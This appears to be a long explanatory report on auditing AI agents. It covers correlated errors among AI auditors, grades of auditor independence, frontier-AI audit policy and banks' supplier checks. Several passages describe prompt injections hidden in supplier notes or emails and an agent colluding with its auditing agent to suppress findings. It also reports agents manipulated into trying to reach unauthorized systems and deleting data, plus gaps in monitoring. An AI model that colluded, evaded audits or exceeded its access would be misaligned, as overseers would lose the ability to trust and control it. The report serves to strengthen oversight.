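For the agent and one auditor, k is 2, and the result is 0.09 + 0.91 × 0.011², or about 9%, which is nine times the figure for independent parties. The auditor catches only about one in ten of the faults that the agent missed. More auditors of the same kind would barely help, because they reduce only the second term, so the total can never fall below γ.

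The same overlap can be written as a correlation ρ between the two parties' misses, which also allows for different miss rates:

chance that both miss = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

In the example, ρ is about 0.89. A related formula gives the number of independent auditors to which n correlated ones are equivalent:

n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

At ρ = 0.5, three auditors are worth 1.5 independent ones, nine are worth 1.8, and no number is worth more than two.

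*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applied this formula to nine models from seven families, which judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The average correlation between their errors was 0.39, which made the nine judges worth about 2.2 independent ones. On 51 of 1,000 items, all nine disagreed with the majority of 100 human annotators. A bank that hired nine AI auditors from different developers might therefore get much less assurance than it expected.

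### The seven steps

Ghanem and Al-Bander turn the grades into a procedure. For the refund agent, it would go as follows:

1. The auditor lists the agent's tools, credentials, memory and connected systems, and does the same for any AI agent that helps with the audit.
2. The auditor records who deploys, hosts, instructs and pays each party.
3. The auditor compares the models, guardrails, tools and hosting on the two sides.
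4. The auditor collects the records on which the opinion will rest, and notes where each came from and what it covers.
5. The auditor attacks the agent, using a setup that differs from the agent's by at least one grade.
6. A named person with the authority to withhold the opinion decides whether to sign it.
7. The report gives the opinion, the three grades and the lowest of them, in a form that software can read.

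Outsiders can check much of this. The bank could compare the list of credentials with the payment company's own list, read the contracts, or have another firm repeat some of the attacks. The third step has to cover the settings in force, because a guardrail product can load only some of its rules without giving a warning. Two auditors who recorded only the product's name and version would both miss that.

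The sixth step keeps AI from issuing the opinion, but it doesn't guarantee that the person who signs has reviewed the work closely. *Generative and Agentic AI Guidance* (FRC, 2026), from Britain's audit regulator, notes that the human in an agentic system may set the goal and then review the work only at specific control points. *AICPA issues two-part AI guidance for financial auditors* (Bacudo, 2026) reports a warning that AI can distort evidence and auditors' judgments unless firms strengthen their supervision. If an auditing agent summarises 30,000 refunds in two pages, the person who signs should at least check some of the original records.

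### The procurement agent and the 5.9% result

Ghanem and Al-Bander apply the grades to a hypothetical agent that compares purchase orders, invoices and delivery receipts and flags any that don't match. They consider four faults. In the first, a supplier's note contains an injection that stops the agent from flagging a mismatch, much like the white text in the refund example. In the second, a supplier submits an invoice twice with different payee details. In the third, an operator rewrites the log of flagged cases. In the fourth, the agent and an auditing agent collude to suppress a finding.

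The main comparison is between three audits. In the first, the agent reports on itself, and the overall grade is 0. In the second, an internal audit team uses another agent from the same model family and reads ordinary logs. Despite the extra effort, the overall grade is still 0 because the team's agent shares too much with the one under audit. In the third, an outside firm uses a different developer's model and a fixed program, and both agents produce evidence of the strongest kind. The overall grade is 2.

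They then estimate the share of faults missed by the agent that each audit would find and report. They multiply the chance that the auditor catches the fault by the chance that someone reports it, and enter zero if the fault leaves no usable record. The table adds three variations on the main audits:

| Audit | Grades for control, sharing and evidence | Injection | Duplicate invoice | Rewritten log | Secret cooperation |
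|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-report | 0, 0, 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Internal team, same model family, ordinary logs | 1, 0, 1 | 5.9% | 5.9% | 0% | 0% |
| Outside firm, same model family, tamper-evident logs | 2, 0, 2 | 8.9% | 8.9% | 90% | 8.9% |
| Internal team, separate technology, strongest evidence | 1, 3, 3 | 51.6% | 60% | 60% | 51.6% |
| Outside firm, separate technology, strongest evidence | 2, 3, 3 | 77.3% | 90% | 90% | 77.3% |
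| Regulator's auditor, separate technology, ordinary logs | 3, 3, 1 | 85.9% | 100% | 0% | 0% |

The 5.9% for a conventional internal audit assumes that each party misses 10% of faults, that shared components cause 90% of those misses, and that an internal team reports 60% of what it catches. Under the first two assumptions, which match the worked example above, the auditor catches 9.9% of the faults that the agent missed, and 60% of 9.9% is 5.9%. If shared components cause 80% to 95% of the misses and the team reports 40% to 80% of what it catches, the result ranges from 2.0% to 15.7%.

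The 5.9% covers only what the second agent adds and leaves out anything the human auditors find themselves, so it is not the success rate of an internal audit department. If an experienced auditor noticed two invoices for the same delivery, the model would still count that fault as missed.

### What a tamper-proof record can leave out

A record that nobody can alter may still cover too little. Suppose the refund agent pays 30,000 refunds in a month, but the connector the auditor uses to read the log returns at most 10,000 entries. The auditor checks every signature and refund in the entries it returns and finds nothing wrong. The evidence could score a 3 even though the auditor never saw two-thirds of the refunds.

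Ghanem and Al-Bander therefore want every important record to come with a statement of its scope, covering whether the reading finished, which events the record was meant to include, and which it excluded and why. In the example, the statement would show that the auditor received 10,000 of 30,000 refunds, so the auditor could draw conclusions only about those 10,000. The report would also give the share of important records that have such a statement.

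A scope statement can be wrong too. If the vendor's engineers can pay refunds directly through the payment server, the agent's log may include all of the agent's refunds, as stated, and still omit those the engineers paid. The auditor needs the payment company's own total to discover the omission.

The scope rule draws on a response to the proposal, written by Joel Hillier of Certisyn, a company that sells verification infrastructure. Certisyn tested its own checking software on 60 clean cases, and the software raised no false alarms. Clean cases are the right kind of test because they expose an auditor who never misses a fault only by flagging everything. With only 60 cases, however, the actual false alarm rate could still be about 5%, which would mean 1,500 false alarms among 30,000 correct refunds.

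### Which conclusions survive

Ghanem and Al-Bander say that they chose their parameters rather than measuring them, and that nobody should quote the results as detection rates for a real system. The assumption about shared misses matters most, and some measurements suggest it is too pessimistic, at least for ordinary mistakes.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, tested how often pairs drawn from 15 models accept the same false claim, reading the models' internal activity in two ways. With one method, errors correlated at 0.36 for models from the same family and 0.26 for models from different families. Under the formula above, with a correlation of 0.36 and miss rates of 10%, a same-family auditor would catch about 58% of the faults the agent missed, compared with 9.9% in the proposal. The 5.9% result would become about 35%.

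The correlations Gorbett and colleagues measured also reverse one of the proposal's conclusions for buyers. In the table above, an internal team with separate technology does far better against injections than an outside firm using the agent's model family. With the measured correlations and the proposal's reporting rates (60% for internal teams, 90% for outside firms), the outside firm would find and report about 52% of the missed faults and the internal team about 40%.

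These figures are also imperfect. They come from judging whether statements are true, which is quite different from auditing an agent, and from models in the same family, which are less alike than two copies of one model. An injection written to fool the refund agent would probably fool an identical auditor that read the same email. The proposal's 90% may be reasonable for that case but too high for an ordinary mistake about a returned kettle.

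A different model family is also no substitute for a good auditor. Gorbett and colleagues found that mixing families changed the share of false claims that both models accepted by less than one percentage point, and the direction of the change differed between the two methods. In the formula, an auditor's higher miss rate can outweigh its lower correlation with the agent. If the refund agent misses 10% of faults, a same-family auditor that misses 5%, with a correlation of 0.36, leaves 2.9% undetected. An auditor from another family that misses 10%, with a correlation of 0.26, leaves 3.3%. The grades measure only independence, so they don't reflect this difference.

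The scores also don't measure the quality of the auditor's questions. An auditor with three 3s could still miss the weak validation code that a less independent auditor would find by asking whether each order belonged to the customer.

Comparing the vendor's log with the payment company's records would probably reveal the deletion, so the claim that rewriting an ordinary log is undetectable is also too strong. It holds if the auditor has only the vendor's log. The comparison doesn't raise the evidence grade, because the grade depends on the weakest important record.

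The overall grade, which is the lowest of the three, is also a rough guide. Among all possible pairs of audits with different overall grades, the audit with the higher grade does better against its worst fault in 70.5% of pairs, worse in 5.4%, and the same in the rest. Audits with an overall grade of 1 range from 0% to 51.6% against their worst fault. These figures come from the model, so they don't show how well the grades would predict real audits. The bank should ask for all three grades. Averaging them would be worse than using the lowest, because a high grade for control could hide a 0 for evidence.

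It seems safe to conclude more generally that extra auditors add less when they share weaknesses. It is less clear whether the miss rate has a floor, however many auditors are added. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) found that 67 models all failed on the same 17 of 330 maths problems, or 5.2%, although the correlations between pairs of models predicted only 2.3%. Some of the 17 may have had faulty answer keys, but the result suggests that some problems defeat every current model.

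Taiko Toeda, who replicated the calculations in the proposal, pointed out that correlations between pairs can't establish how high such a floor is. Some faults may be invisible to every auditor, or faults may only vary in difficulty, in which case enough auditors would eventually find nearly all of them. Ghanem and Al-Bander accept this, and show that both explanations can fit the same results for one and two reviewers.

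The vendor could test this by planting 300 faults in a copy of the refund agent's records and running several AI auditors on them. With the miss rate and correlation that the proposal uses for auditors from different developers, three auditors would all miss the same 14 or so faults if there is a floor and the same 10 or so if there isn't. Those counts are too close to tell apart. With nine auditors, the count would be about 14 with a floor and about 3 without one.

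## Government and international rules on who may audit

Ghanem and Al-Bander's grades have no legal force. US accountants need a licence to sign a SOC 2 report, but almost anyone can call themselves an AI auditor, so the refund agent's vendor can hire whoever it likes. Governments and standards organisations have started to deal with this, mostly through voluntary schemes.

### The White House accord

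On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a two-page accord on frontier models, the most capable AI models of their time. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers of controls. Each leaves a good deal to the company:

| Layer | What the company agrees to do | What it can decide for itself |
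|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, and keep them from entering computer systems in unintended ways | Which controls to use and what counts as a failure |
| Internal team | Check that the controls work and that someone fixes any problems | Whether the team can delay a release |
| Outside auditor or evaluator | Have an independent party assess whether the controls work | Who does it, for how long and with what access |
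| Board committee | Have independent directors receive the reports and make sure problems are fixed | Whether anyone outside the company sees the reports |

In the third layer, an outside firm assesses whether the controls are "operating as intended", according to Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026). The company decides what the controls are intended to do. If a developer set its monitoring software to read one in ten of its agents' sessions, and the software did so, an auditor could truthfully report that the control worked.

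*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists the dates that the companies and the administration's AI task force agreed on in December. By 31 December 2026, each company should have formed its internal team, hired an outside auditor and announced a roadmap for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it should have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to have held a board committee meeting to review compliance. The auditor has no deadline for finishing. A company could therefore sign the audit contract a month before it settles the standards to audit against, and its directors could hold their first review without any audit findings.

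The White House's December statement also describes the auditor's job differently, calling for an auditor "to monitor model safety", according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. A firm that monitors safety would presumably watch the models continuously, while a firm that assesses controls might visit for three weeks and read the company's own monitoring reports. A company could hire a firm for either job and claim to have kept its promise.

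Trump called the accord "morally binding", but the administration announced no way to enforce it (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarised the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026), written for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, calls the accord in many ways a positive step toward self-regulation. The promise may have some effect even without penalties, since customers and journalists can ask each company in January who its auditor is.

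Desai, the chief executive of Schellman, objects that the accord doesn't define who qualifies to carry out the assessments, how independent they must be or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could keep the same promise with assessments of very different rigour. In her example, a firm helps design a developer's controls, agrees to assess them within a narrow scope and then issues a favourable report. She wants minimum qualifications for assessors, disclosure of commercial relationships, transparent methods and independent quality review, with accreditation where appropriate.

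Schellman sells accredited AI assurance, so such rules would probably bring it clients. They might also exclude nonprofit evaluators that know the models well but hold no accreditation. Desai acknowledges that experience in assurance doesn't automatically qualify a firm to assess every aspect of an AI system. Going by the accord's text, her objection is correct, though not new. NTIA concluded in March 2024 that independent evaluations presented as audits would need criteria for both the audit and the auditor, and it reported calls for auditors to have professional licences and undergo peer review.

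### The ISO route

For one kind of audit, an older system already deals with much of what Desai describes. ISO and IEC, two international standards organisations, published ISO/IEC 42001 in December 2023. It sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities and routines through which an organisation manages its AI. Other standards apply to the organisations that check compliance:

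| Organisation | Main standard | What it has to show or check |
|---|---|---|
| The refund agent's vendor | ISO/IEC 42001 | That it identifies AI risks, assigns responsibility for them, reviews its own work and corrects problems |
| A certification body, such as Schellman or BSI | ISO/IEC 42006, with the general rules in ISO/IEC 17021-1 | Whether the vendor's management system meets ISO/IEC 42001 |
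| A national accreditation body, such as ANAB | ISO/IEC 17011 | Whether the certification body is competent and impartial |

ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, adds requirements specific to AI, such as what auditors need to know about the technology. The general rules forbid a certification body from consulting on the management systems it certifies, which rules out the conflict in Desai's example. They also require yearly follow-up audits and a new full audit every three years. The accreditation body inspects the certifier's files, watches some of its audits and can suspend it. AIUC, by contrast, accredits the auditors for its own scheme.

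The vendor still pays the certifier, and the certifier pays the accreditation body. But a certifier that loses its accreditation may lose most of its clients for that standard, which is a much bigger threat than losing one vendor that wanted an easier audit. This protection depends on how well the accreditation body inspects certifiers, and it doesn't apply to firms that sell certificates without accreditation, which is generally legal. The bank should check the accreditation body's register to confirm that the vendor's certifier is accredited for ISO/IEC 42001.

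Nobody in this chain has to test how the refund agent behaves. The certification auditor would ask whether the vendor had assessed the agent's risks, made someone responsible for them and recorded its tests. The vendor could show a test plan, a manager's signature accepting the remaining risk, and a risk assessment that lists prompt injection. The auditor would check that these documents exist and that staff follow them, but wouldn't normally send the agent an email with instructions hidden in white text. The accreditation assessor would check the auditor's work and wouldn't test the agent either.

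The omission is partly deliberate. A management system can cover 50 agents and remain useful after the vendor replaces a model, while a test result applies to one configuration. A vendor with a good management system is also more likely to retest after a change. The bank can treat the certificate as modest evidence of how the vendor runs its business, but should get evidence about the agent elsewhere.

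### Britain's roadmap and the European requirements

The UK government's 2025 roadmap concerns the quality of the people who do assurance work. The government valued the British assurance market at £1.01 billion in 2024 and thought it could exceed £18.8 billion by 2035 if barriers to AI adoption fell. Much of that market is companies checking their own AI, and third-party firms make up a relatively small part.

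The government considered certifying professionals, certifying assurance methods and accrediting firms, and chose to start with professionals. It planned to bring together interested organisations to write a voluntary code of ethics, a description of the skills an assessor needs, and guidance on the information clients should provide. It also announced an £11 million fund for new assurance methods. Starting with people makes sense while the technical standards are immature, because an accreditation body needs a settled standard to inspect a firm against. But a qualified assessor can still do a superficial job if the client limits the scope. The government that published the roadmap left office in 2026, so the bank shouldn't assume that a British professional qualification is coming soon.

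Britain has had more influence on the technical requirements. Its January 2025 code of practice on AI security became the basis for EN 304 223, a standard from the European standards organisation ETSI. The standard's 13 principles cover an AI system from design to disposal. A vendor that claims to follow it must give an AI system only the permissions it needs on other systems, and must test the system's security before release. An account that lets the refund agent pay any sum would break the rule on permissions.

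EN 304 223 recommends but doesn't require independent security testers with skills relevant to AI, so a vendor could follow the standard and have its own engineers do all the testing. The standard also doesn't create a register of qualified testers. Compliance is voluntary unless a customer's contract requires it.

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act legally requires high-risk AI systems to be accurate, robust and secure enough for their purpose. Providers must guard against attacks such as poisoned training data and inputs designed to make a model fail. The EU planned to apply these duties to most high-risk systems from August 2026, but has postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

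The refund agent probably isn't a high-risk system, because handling complaints and refunds isn't on the list. If the bank later let the agent assess customers' creditworthiness, Article 15 would apply, but the vendor usually still wouldn't need an outside auditor, because providers assess their own compliance for most of the listed uses. The main exceptions are some biometric systems and products that already require outside approval. These are assessed by "notified bodies", organisations that national authorities have designated after checking their competence and independence. European law's detailed rules on who may audit therefore apply to few AI agents.

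Brundage and colleagues explain that developers of the most capable general-purpose models who sign an EU code of practice must undergo independent external evaluations, at least to the extent that they can find qualified assessors. Signing is voluntary but helps a company show that it complies with the AI Act. As of January 2026, many developers had signed, but Meta had not. The condition about finding assessors is reasonable in a small field, but it gives developers an excuse to skip evaluation if nobody checks how hard they looked.

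### Standards and draft laws in the United States

CAISI, which tested agents against planted instructions, is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In February 2026 it began an AI Agent Standards Initiative to support industry standards, open protocols, and research on agents' security and identity. The initiative could eventually give auditors better criteria. If the refund agent had a standard form of identity, an auditor could more easily check which payments it had made and on whose authority. The initiative doesn't determine which firms are qualified to audit.

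CAISI also evaluates models itself under agreements with developers. NIST reports that CAISI has completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, and that developers often supply versions with reduced or removed safeguards. Testers need these versions to learn what a model could do if an attacker got past the safeguards. A government tester doesn't depend on the developer's fees, which removes one of the main conflicts of interest. However, the agreements are voluntary. The evaluations also concentrate on national security, so they would provide little evidence about, for example, whether an agent pays refunds too easily.

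Congress has considered going further. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a discussion draft from June, groups transparency, independent verification and whistleblower protections in one subtitle. In July, Republican congressman Jay Obernolte, who had also worked on the June draft, put forward a narrower bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). The "I" and "E" in "FRONTIER" stand for "Independent Evaluation".

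A federal law could settle what the accord leaves open by naming a body to approve auditors and giving those auditors a right of access. Such a law looked unlikely in the autumn. Duball reported that Trump still opposed legislation and that Congress was at an impasse. Trump also told reporters that it was very hard for outsiders to get into these models because they are so complex. That is true for auditors who can only send prompts, but being able to read the training records and question the engineers would make it less difficult.

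### Four levels of assurance for frontier developers

Brundage and colleagues proposed a more detailed system in January 2026, eight months before the accord. An audit would verify a developer's claims about safety and security, and evaluate its practices against its own policies, the law and industry standards. The report would state one of four levels of assurance, which depend on the auditor's time and access:

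| Level | Duration and rough cost | Access | What the auditor could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | A few weeks to a few months, $300,000–$600,000 | Queries to several versions of a model, and a few internal documents | Undisclosed systems, and any deliberate concealment |
| 2, moderate | Several months or more, $1 million or more | Some model internals, samples of training and testing records, and staff interviews | Problems outside the sample, and sophisticated fraud |
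| 3, high | Several years, several million dollars a year | All models, training data and relevant staff, with continuous monitoring | Extremely sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring itself |
| 4, very high | Continuous, several million dollars a year | Tamper-evident records, unannounced inspections and several separate audit teams | Entirely new ways to evade the checks |

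Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that the cost estimates are loose. They recommend level 1 as a minimum for frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. In January they considered level 1 achievable immediately and expected level 2 to be ready by mid-year. They thought level 3 might be possible in early 2027 and level 4 in late 2027, if large investments began soon.

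The accord leaves the level of audit open. One signatory could pay an outside auditor $300,000 to query a single model for three weeks, while another could pay several million dollars a year for outside auditors who can read its internal messages about safety. If each company had to publish the level of its audit, customers could at least tell the two apart.

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine the whole company, because a correct finding about one part can mislead people about the rest. A developer may have a well-protected public chatbot and a riskier model that only its staff use. It may also guard its public service well but store its model weights carelessly, so a thief could run the stolen model without the safeguards.

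Developers have good reason to worry about giving outsiders this much access, since a leak could expose valuable secrets. Brundage and colleagues suggest borrowing methods from company mergers, where selected people examine confidential files in a closed environment and take no part in commercial decisions that could use the information. Auditors could work on the developer's premises or on monitored devices. The developer shouldn't be able to watch the tests or train its models on them. If it refused access without a good reason, the auditor would assume the worst about what it withheld, as financial auditors sometimes do.

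Giving outside evaluators deep access can produce useful results even when no law requires it. In 2026, outside evaluators found gaps in the system OpenAI used to monitor its agents, and OpenAI then widened the system's coverage.

There may not be enough qualified people to do these audits. Brundage and colleagues estimated that only a few hundred full-time employees worked on outside safety evaluations of frontier AI, including those at government institutes. Six companies that must all hire an auditor by 31 December will compete for some of the same people. A lead auditor could subcontract parts of the work to specialists in fields such as biology or computer security, while remaining responsible for the conclusions. This would help, but the lead auditor would need to know enough to notice when a specialist had done a poor job.

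Governments could also do the most sensitive work themselves. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) compares the auditing systems of nine other industries and recommends that public bodies take part directly in safety-critical evaluations that require access to a model's internals. Under public oversight, private firms could handle governance and security audits and tests that only need queries. A large jurisdiction such as the US or the EU might need hundreds of public employees for the public role. Brundage and colleagues put the UK AI Security Institute at over 100 technical staff and describe CAISI as having substantially fewer resources, so private firms will probably do most of the work for the next few years.

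### Auditors paid by the companies they audit

The company being audited usually chooses and pays the auditor, as with SOC 2 reports. Brundage and colleagues want a rule that payment can't depend on the findings, but they point out that an auditor may still soften a report to keep the client or to keep access to its future models.

Some proposed remedies would still let developers pay their auditors but would limit the conflict of interest. Lead auditors could not own shares in the company they audit. People who moved between a developer and an audit firm would have to wait before working on that developer's audits, and firms would keep consulting separate from auditing. Contracts would follow standard terms, so a developer couldn't shop around for an auditor willing to accept less access.

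Brundage and colleagues also want audit firms to avoid depending on one client. In other fields, a client that provides more than 10% or 15% of a firm's annual fees counts as a threat to its independence. A firm whose only work was auditing all six of the accord's signatories for equal fees would get about 17% of its income from each, exceeding both limits. To keep a $1 million audit below 10%, a firm would need more than $10 million in annual fees. Large accounting firms could easily meet that condition, but small specialists that know more about testing models could not. Brundage and colleagues accept that frontier AI may need a higher limit.

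Other remedies change who pays for audits. The money could come from insurers, a regulator-run fund, business customers or an industry levy. If each of the six signatories paid $2 million a year into a fund, the $12 million would cover two level 2 audits of each company at the lowest estimated price. The fund's administrator would choose the auditors, so a developer couldn't replace one that reported problems.

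The best evidence for this approach comes from a pollution experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, which Esther Duflo and colleagues reported in 2013. Factories there normally chose and paid the firms that measured their emissions. For some of the factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had other people repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and the factories reduced their pollution. The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much the source of payment mattered by itself. Smoke measurements are also easier to repeat than assessments of a company's safety practices.

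Brundage and colleagues think it is particularly promising to have insurers or regulators pay for audits, though they don't recommend a specific model. AIUC, which employs two of the paper's contributors, would probably benefit if insurers paid. Having insurers pay would work less well for the worst accidents, because the losses could exceed the policy's limit and the insurer has little financial reason to worry about the excess.

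Business customers could do something similar on a smaller scale. Ten banks that used the same refund agent could each contribute $20,000 to a $200,000 audit and choose the auditor together. An eleventh bank might wait for the others to pay and then ask for the report, so the group would need a rule about who could see it. The vendor would also have to give the auditor access, which ten customers could demand more effectively than one.

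Auditors need oversight, whoever pays them. Brundage and colleagues propose a nonprofit "auditor of auditors", modelled on the board that has overseen the auditors of US public companies since the Enron scandal. It could inspect audits and revoke an audit firm's accreditation, and the government would approve its standards. Accreditation under ISO/IEC 42006 already provides some of this oversight, but only for audits of management systems. A new body could also check whether auditors had attacked the model competently and examined enough of the company.

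Brundage has a stake in the proposal because in 2025 he co-founded a nonprofit that promotes outside audits of frontier AI. In *The Launch of AVERI*, he describes its aim as making them "effective and universal". Some of his co-authors work for evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research, which could gain business from an audit requirement. The proposal would also restrict such organisations, including a ban at level 3 on taking money from the companies they audit. Brundage and colleagues wanted progress by the end of 2026 on other ways to pay auditors. The accord's signatories have the same deadline for hiring their auditors, and the accord does not prevent them from choosing and paying those auditors themselves.

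## The Financial Stability Board's practices and a bank's supplier assessment

The bank can't choose who audits the refund agent's vendor, but it remains responsible for what the agent does to its customers. Its supervisor will expect it to have checked the vendor first. Banks have run such checks for decades because they outsource much of their computing. Their procedures work best for products that stay roughly the same between reviews, which agents rarely do.

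### Twelve voluntary practices

The Financial Stability Board (FSB) has tried to adapt these procedures to AI. The FSB's *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) came out as a draft on 10 June, with four practices on governing AI across an institution and eight on managing individual uses. Applied to the refund agent, they would mean roughly the following:

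| Practice | What the bank would do |
|---|---|
| 1. Strategic direction and oversight | Have the board decide whether agents may spend money without a person's approval |
| 2. Governance and accountability | Name an owner for the agent, and have other people challenge the owner's assessment |
| 3. Risk management framework | Record the agent, its tools and its limits |
| 4. Organisational adaptability | Revise its rules after incidents and near misses |
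| 5. Materiality and risk assessment | Rate the agent before buying it, and again later |
| 6. Selection | Ask whether an ordinary online refund form would do the job |
| 7. Data governance | Check that the refund policy and order records are accurate and secure |
| 8. Explainability and transparency | Tell customers that they are writing to an AI |
| 9. Performance management | Set pass marks, test before launch and keep testing |
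| 10. Human oversight | Require approval for large refunds, and check that staff read what they approve |
| 11. Cyber and ICT risk management | Limit the agent's permissions and rehearse an attack |
| 12. Third-party risk management | Examine the vendor, secure audit rights and plan for its failure |

The final version appeared on 15 October. It keeps the twelve practices and adds material on agents, documentation, transparency and third-party risks, according to DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026). In one case study, a large life insurer found during testing that people could manipulate its agents into trying to access unauthorized systems. One agent tried to delete data files. A bank citing the practices in a contract should use the October wording, because the FSB revised the section on suppliers.

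The practices aren't binding, but they are likely to influence supervisors, according to Skadden's *The FSB's Sound Practices for Responsible AI Adoption* (2026), a law firm's briefing on the draft. The Global Financial Markets Association (GFMA), which lobbies for large banks and securities firms, supported the draft but worried about this influence. GFMA (2026) asked the FSB to make clear that its examples, such as keeping an AI inventory in dedicated software, are not requirements. That seems reasonable, because a bank with three AI tools can list them in a spreadsheet, as some banks already do.

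### From inventory to exit

A bank begins a third-party risk assessment by listing its suppliers and the services they provide. It then rates each service by importance, collects evidence about the supplier, negotiates a contract, monitors the service and keeps a plan for leaving the supplier.

The inventory can miss AI that a supplier adds to existing software. The refund agent's vendor may have supplied the bank's email software for years, and the agent could arrive as a new feature in a routine update. The FSB reports that some large banks read suppliers' release notes to catch such features. For agents, some banks also record the tools, components and guardrails. The bank would need to record the vendor's own suppliers too, including the model's developer and the cloud host. It may have no contract with either, so it depends on the vendor to identify them and to report when they change.

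For the rating, the FSB separates materiality (how much the bank depends on a use of AI) from risk (how much harm that use could do). If the refund agent stopped working, staff would answer emails late but the bank would keep operating, so the agent's materiality is low. Its risk is high because it can spend money and read customers' addresses. A bank that sorts suppliers by annual spending could put the agent's vendor in the same group as its stationery supplier and send it a short questionnaire. In its response to the draft, AIUC suggested better measures, including the largest sum an agent can move, how fast it can move it, how many sensitive records it can read, and how long staff would need to detect and reverse an error. The bank can estimate all of these before it signs a contract.

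The bank then sends the questionnaire and requests documents. A vendor that tried 20 prompt injections and a vendor that tried 6,000 can both truthfully answer yes to "Do you test for prompt injection?", so the bank should ask for counts, dates and model versions. The vendor won't be able to answer some questions, such as how the model was trained, because only the model's developer knows. GFMA complains that banks must prove to supervisors that they manage AI risks even though AI providers hold most of the information about those risks. GFMA wants providers to supply standard documents, such as certificates, audit records and system cards, which summarise a system's uses and limits. These would save everyone time, but the FSB concedes that existing documents generally don't address the particular risks of financial firms and may not explain how to connect a system safely.

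If a supplier can't or won't provide enough information, the FSB suggests compensating controls. The bank could test more before launch, start with minor tasks, supervise the agent more closely, or obtain warranties and indemnities. These controls are poor substitutes for one another. For example, an indemnity might cover a stolen refund, but it can't make a customer's leaked address private again. If no control reduces the risk enough, the bank may decide not to use the product.

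The contract should give the bank rights to monitor the vendor, audit it and obtain information, and should include terms on data, continuity and termination. Notice of changes may be the most valuable clause for the refund agent, because the FSB warns that suppliers may replace an underlying model without adequate notice. The bank could require the vendor to stay on a named model version, give 30 days' notice before replacing it, and let the bank test the new one first. However, if the model's developer retires a version with only two weeks' notice, the vendor can't give the bank 30 days, and the clause only gives the bank grounds for complaint.

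GFMA argues that banks may lack the bargaining power to obtain protective terms. This is plausible for a bank negotiating with a leading model developer, but less so for one that would be a small vendor's biggest customer.

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, gives banks some help with audit rights. A contract for computing services that support a critical or important function must give the bank, any auditor it appoints and its supervisor unrestricted rights to inspect and audit the supplier, though the parties can agree on other forms of assurance if an inspection would affect the supplier's other clients. The refund agent probably doesn't support a critical function, because the bank could manage without it. In that case, DORA requires a shorter list of terms that doesn't include this audit right, so the bank has to negotiate the right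 without legal leverage.

US banks have less law to rely on when they seek audit rights. The banking regulators' joint 2023 guidance on third-party relationships advises a bank to consider these rights when it negotiates a contract, but it doesn't have the force of law.

After the launch, a yearly review would be much too slow for a vendor that changes its agent's instructions 180 times a year. The bank can detect some changes itself, even if nobody gave notice, by sending the agent the same 300 test emails every night, with payments switched off, and comparing its decisions with the correct ones. If the agent usually gets about three wrong and one night gets 15 wrong, chance is very unlikely to be the cause, and the bank can ask the vendor what changed. The test would miss a change that affects only unusual emails, such as a new weakness to hidden text. The FSB also recommends watching which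 tools and records an agent uses, since an agent that starts reading more customer files than its task requires may be malfunctioning or under attack.

For the exit plan, the FSB suggests arranging an alternative supplier or keeping the ability to do the work by hand. A million emails a year is about 2,700 a day. At five minutes each, a day's emails would take around 230 hours to answer, or 30 people working every day of the year. A bank that has moved those people to other jobs can't get them back quickly. Switching to another vendor may not help either if both vendors use the same faulty model. GFMA adds that AI providers' guardrails, logs and controls are often proprietary, so a bank that switches may have to rebuild them. It also asks the FSB to be realistic about exit plans. One realistic option is to start with a pilot covering 5% of the emails, which two people could take over from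 the agent.

### Independent challenge and testing

The customer-service department wants the refund agent because it would reduce the department's workload, so someone else should check the department's reasoning. Banks often organise such checks as three lines of defence. The department assesses the agent's benefits and risks, the risk department challenges that assessment, and internal audit later checks whether both did their jobs properly. Under practice 2, the people who test and audit the system should work separately from those who develop it, and should have enough skill and authority to challenge them.

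GFMA would let business departments test low-risk uses without involving the second line. That is sensible for a tool that summarises meetings, but the refund agent should not qualify because it has access to money and addresses.

AIUC wants the assessment of a material or high-risk use to end in a written conclusion about the specific deployment. It wants banks to consider an outside assessor if they lack the skill, independence or access to judge the deployment themselves, or if the agent has substantial autonomy or affects customers. Nearly every agent that answers customers would meet at least one of these conditions, and AIUC sells such assessments. To its credit, it doesn't ask the FSB to prescribe a particular certification scheme. But a lack of skill or access is a much better reason to hire an assessor than autonomy alone, because a bank with a competent testing team may understand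 its own configuration better than an outsider would.

The FSB prefers that banks set pass marks before they see test results. Testers should also judge the actions an agent takes to reach its goal. An agent that pays the right refund after reading 40 other customers' orders has achieved its goal but should fail the test. The bank must also be willing to act on a bad result. The FSB describes a large bank that postponed a machine-learning model for its trading business, partly because tests showed that the model didn't consistently outperform the existing one.

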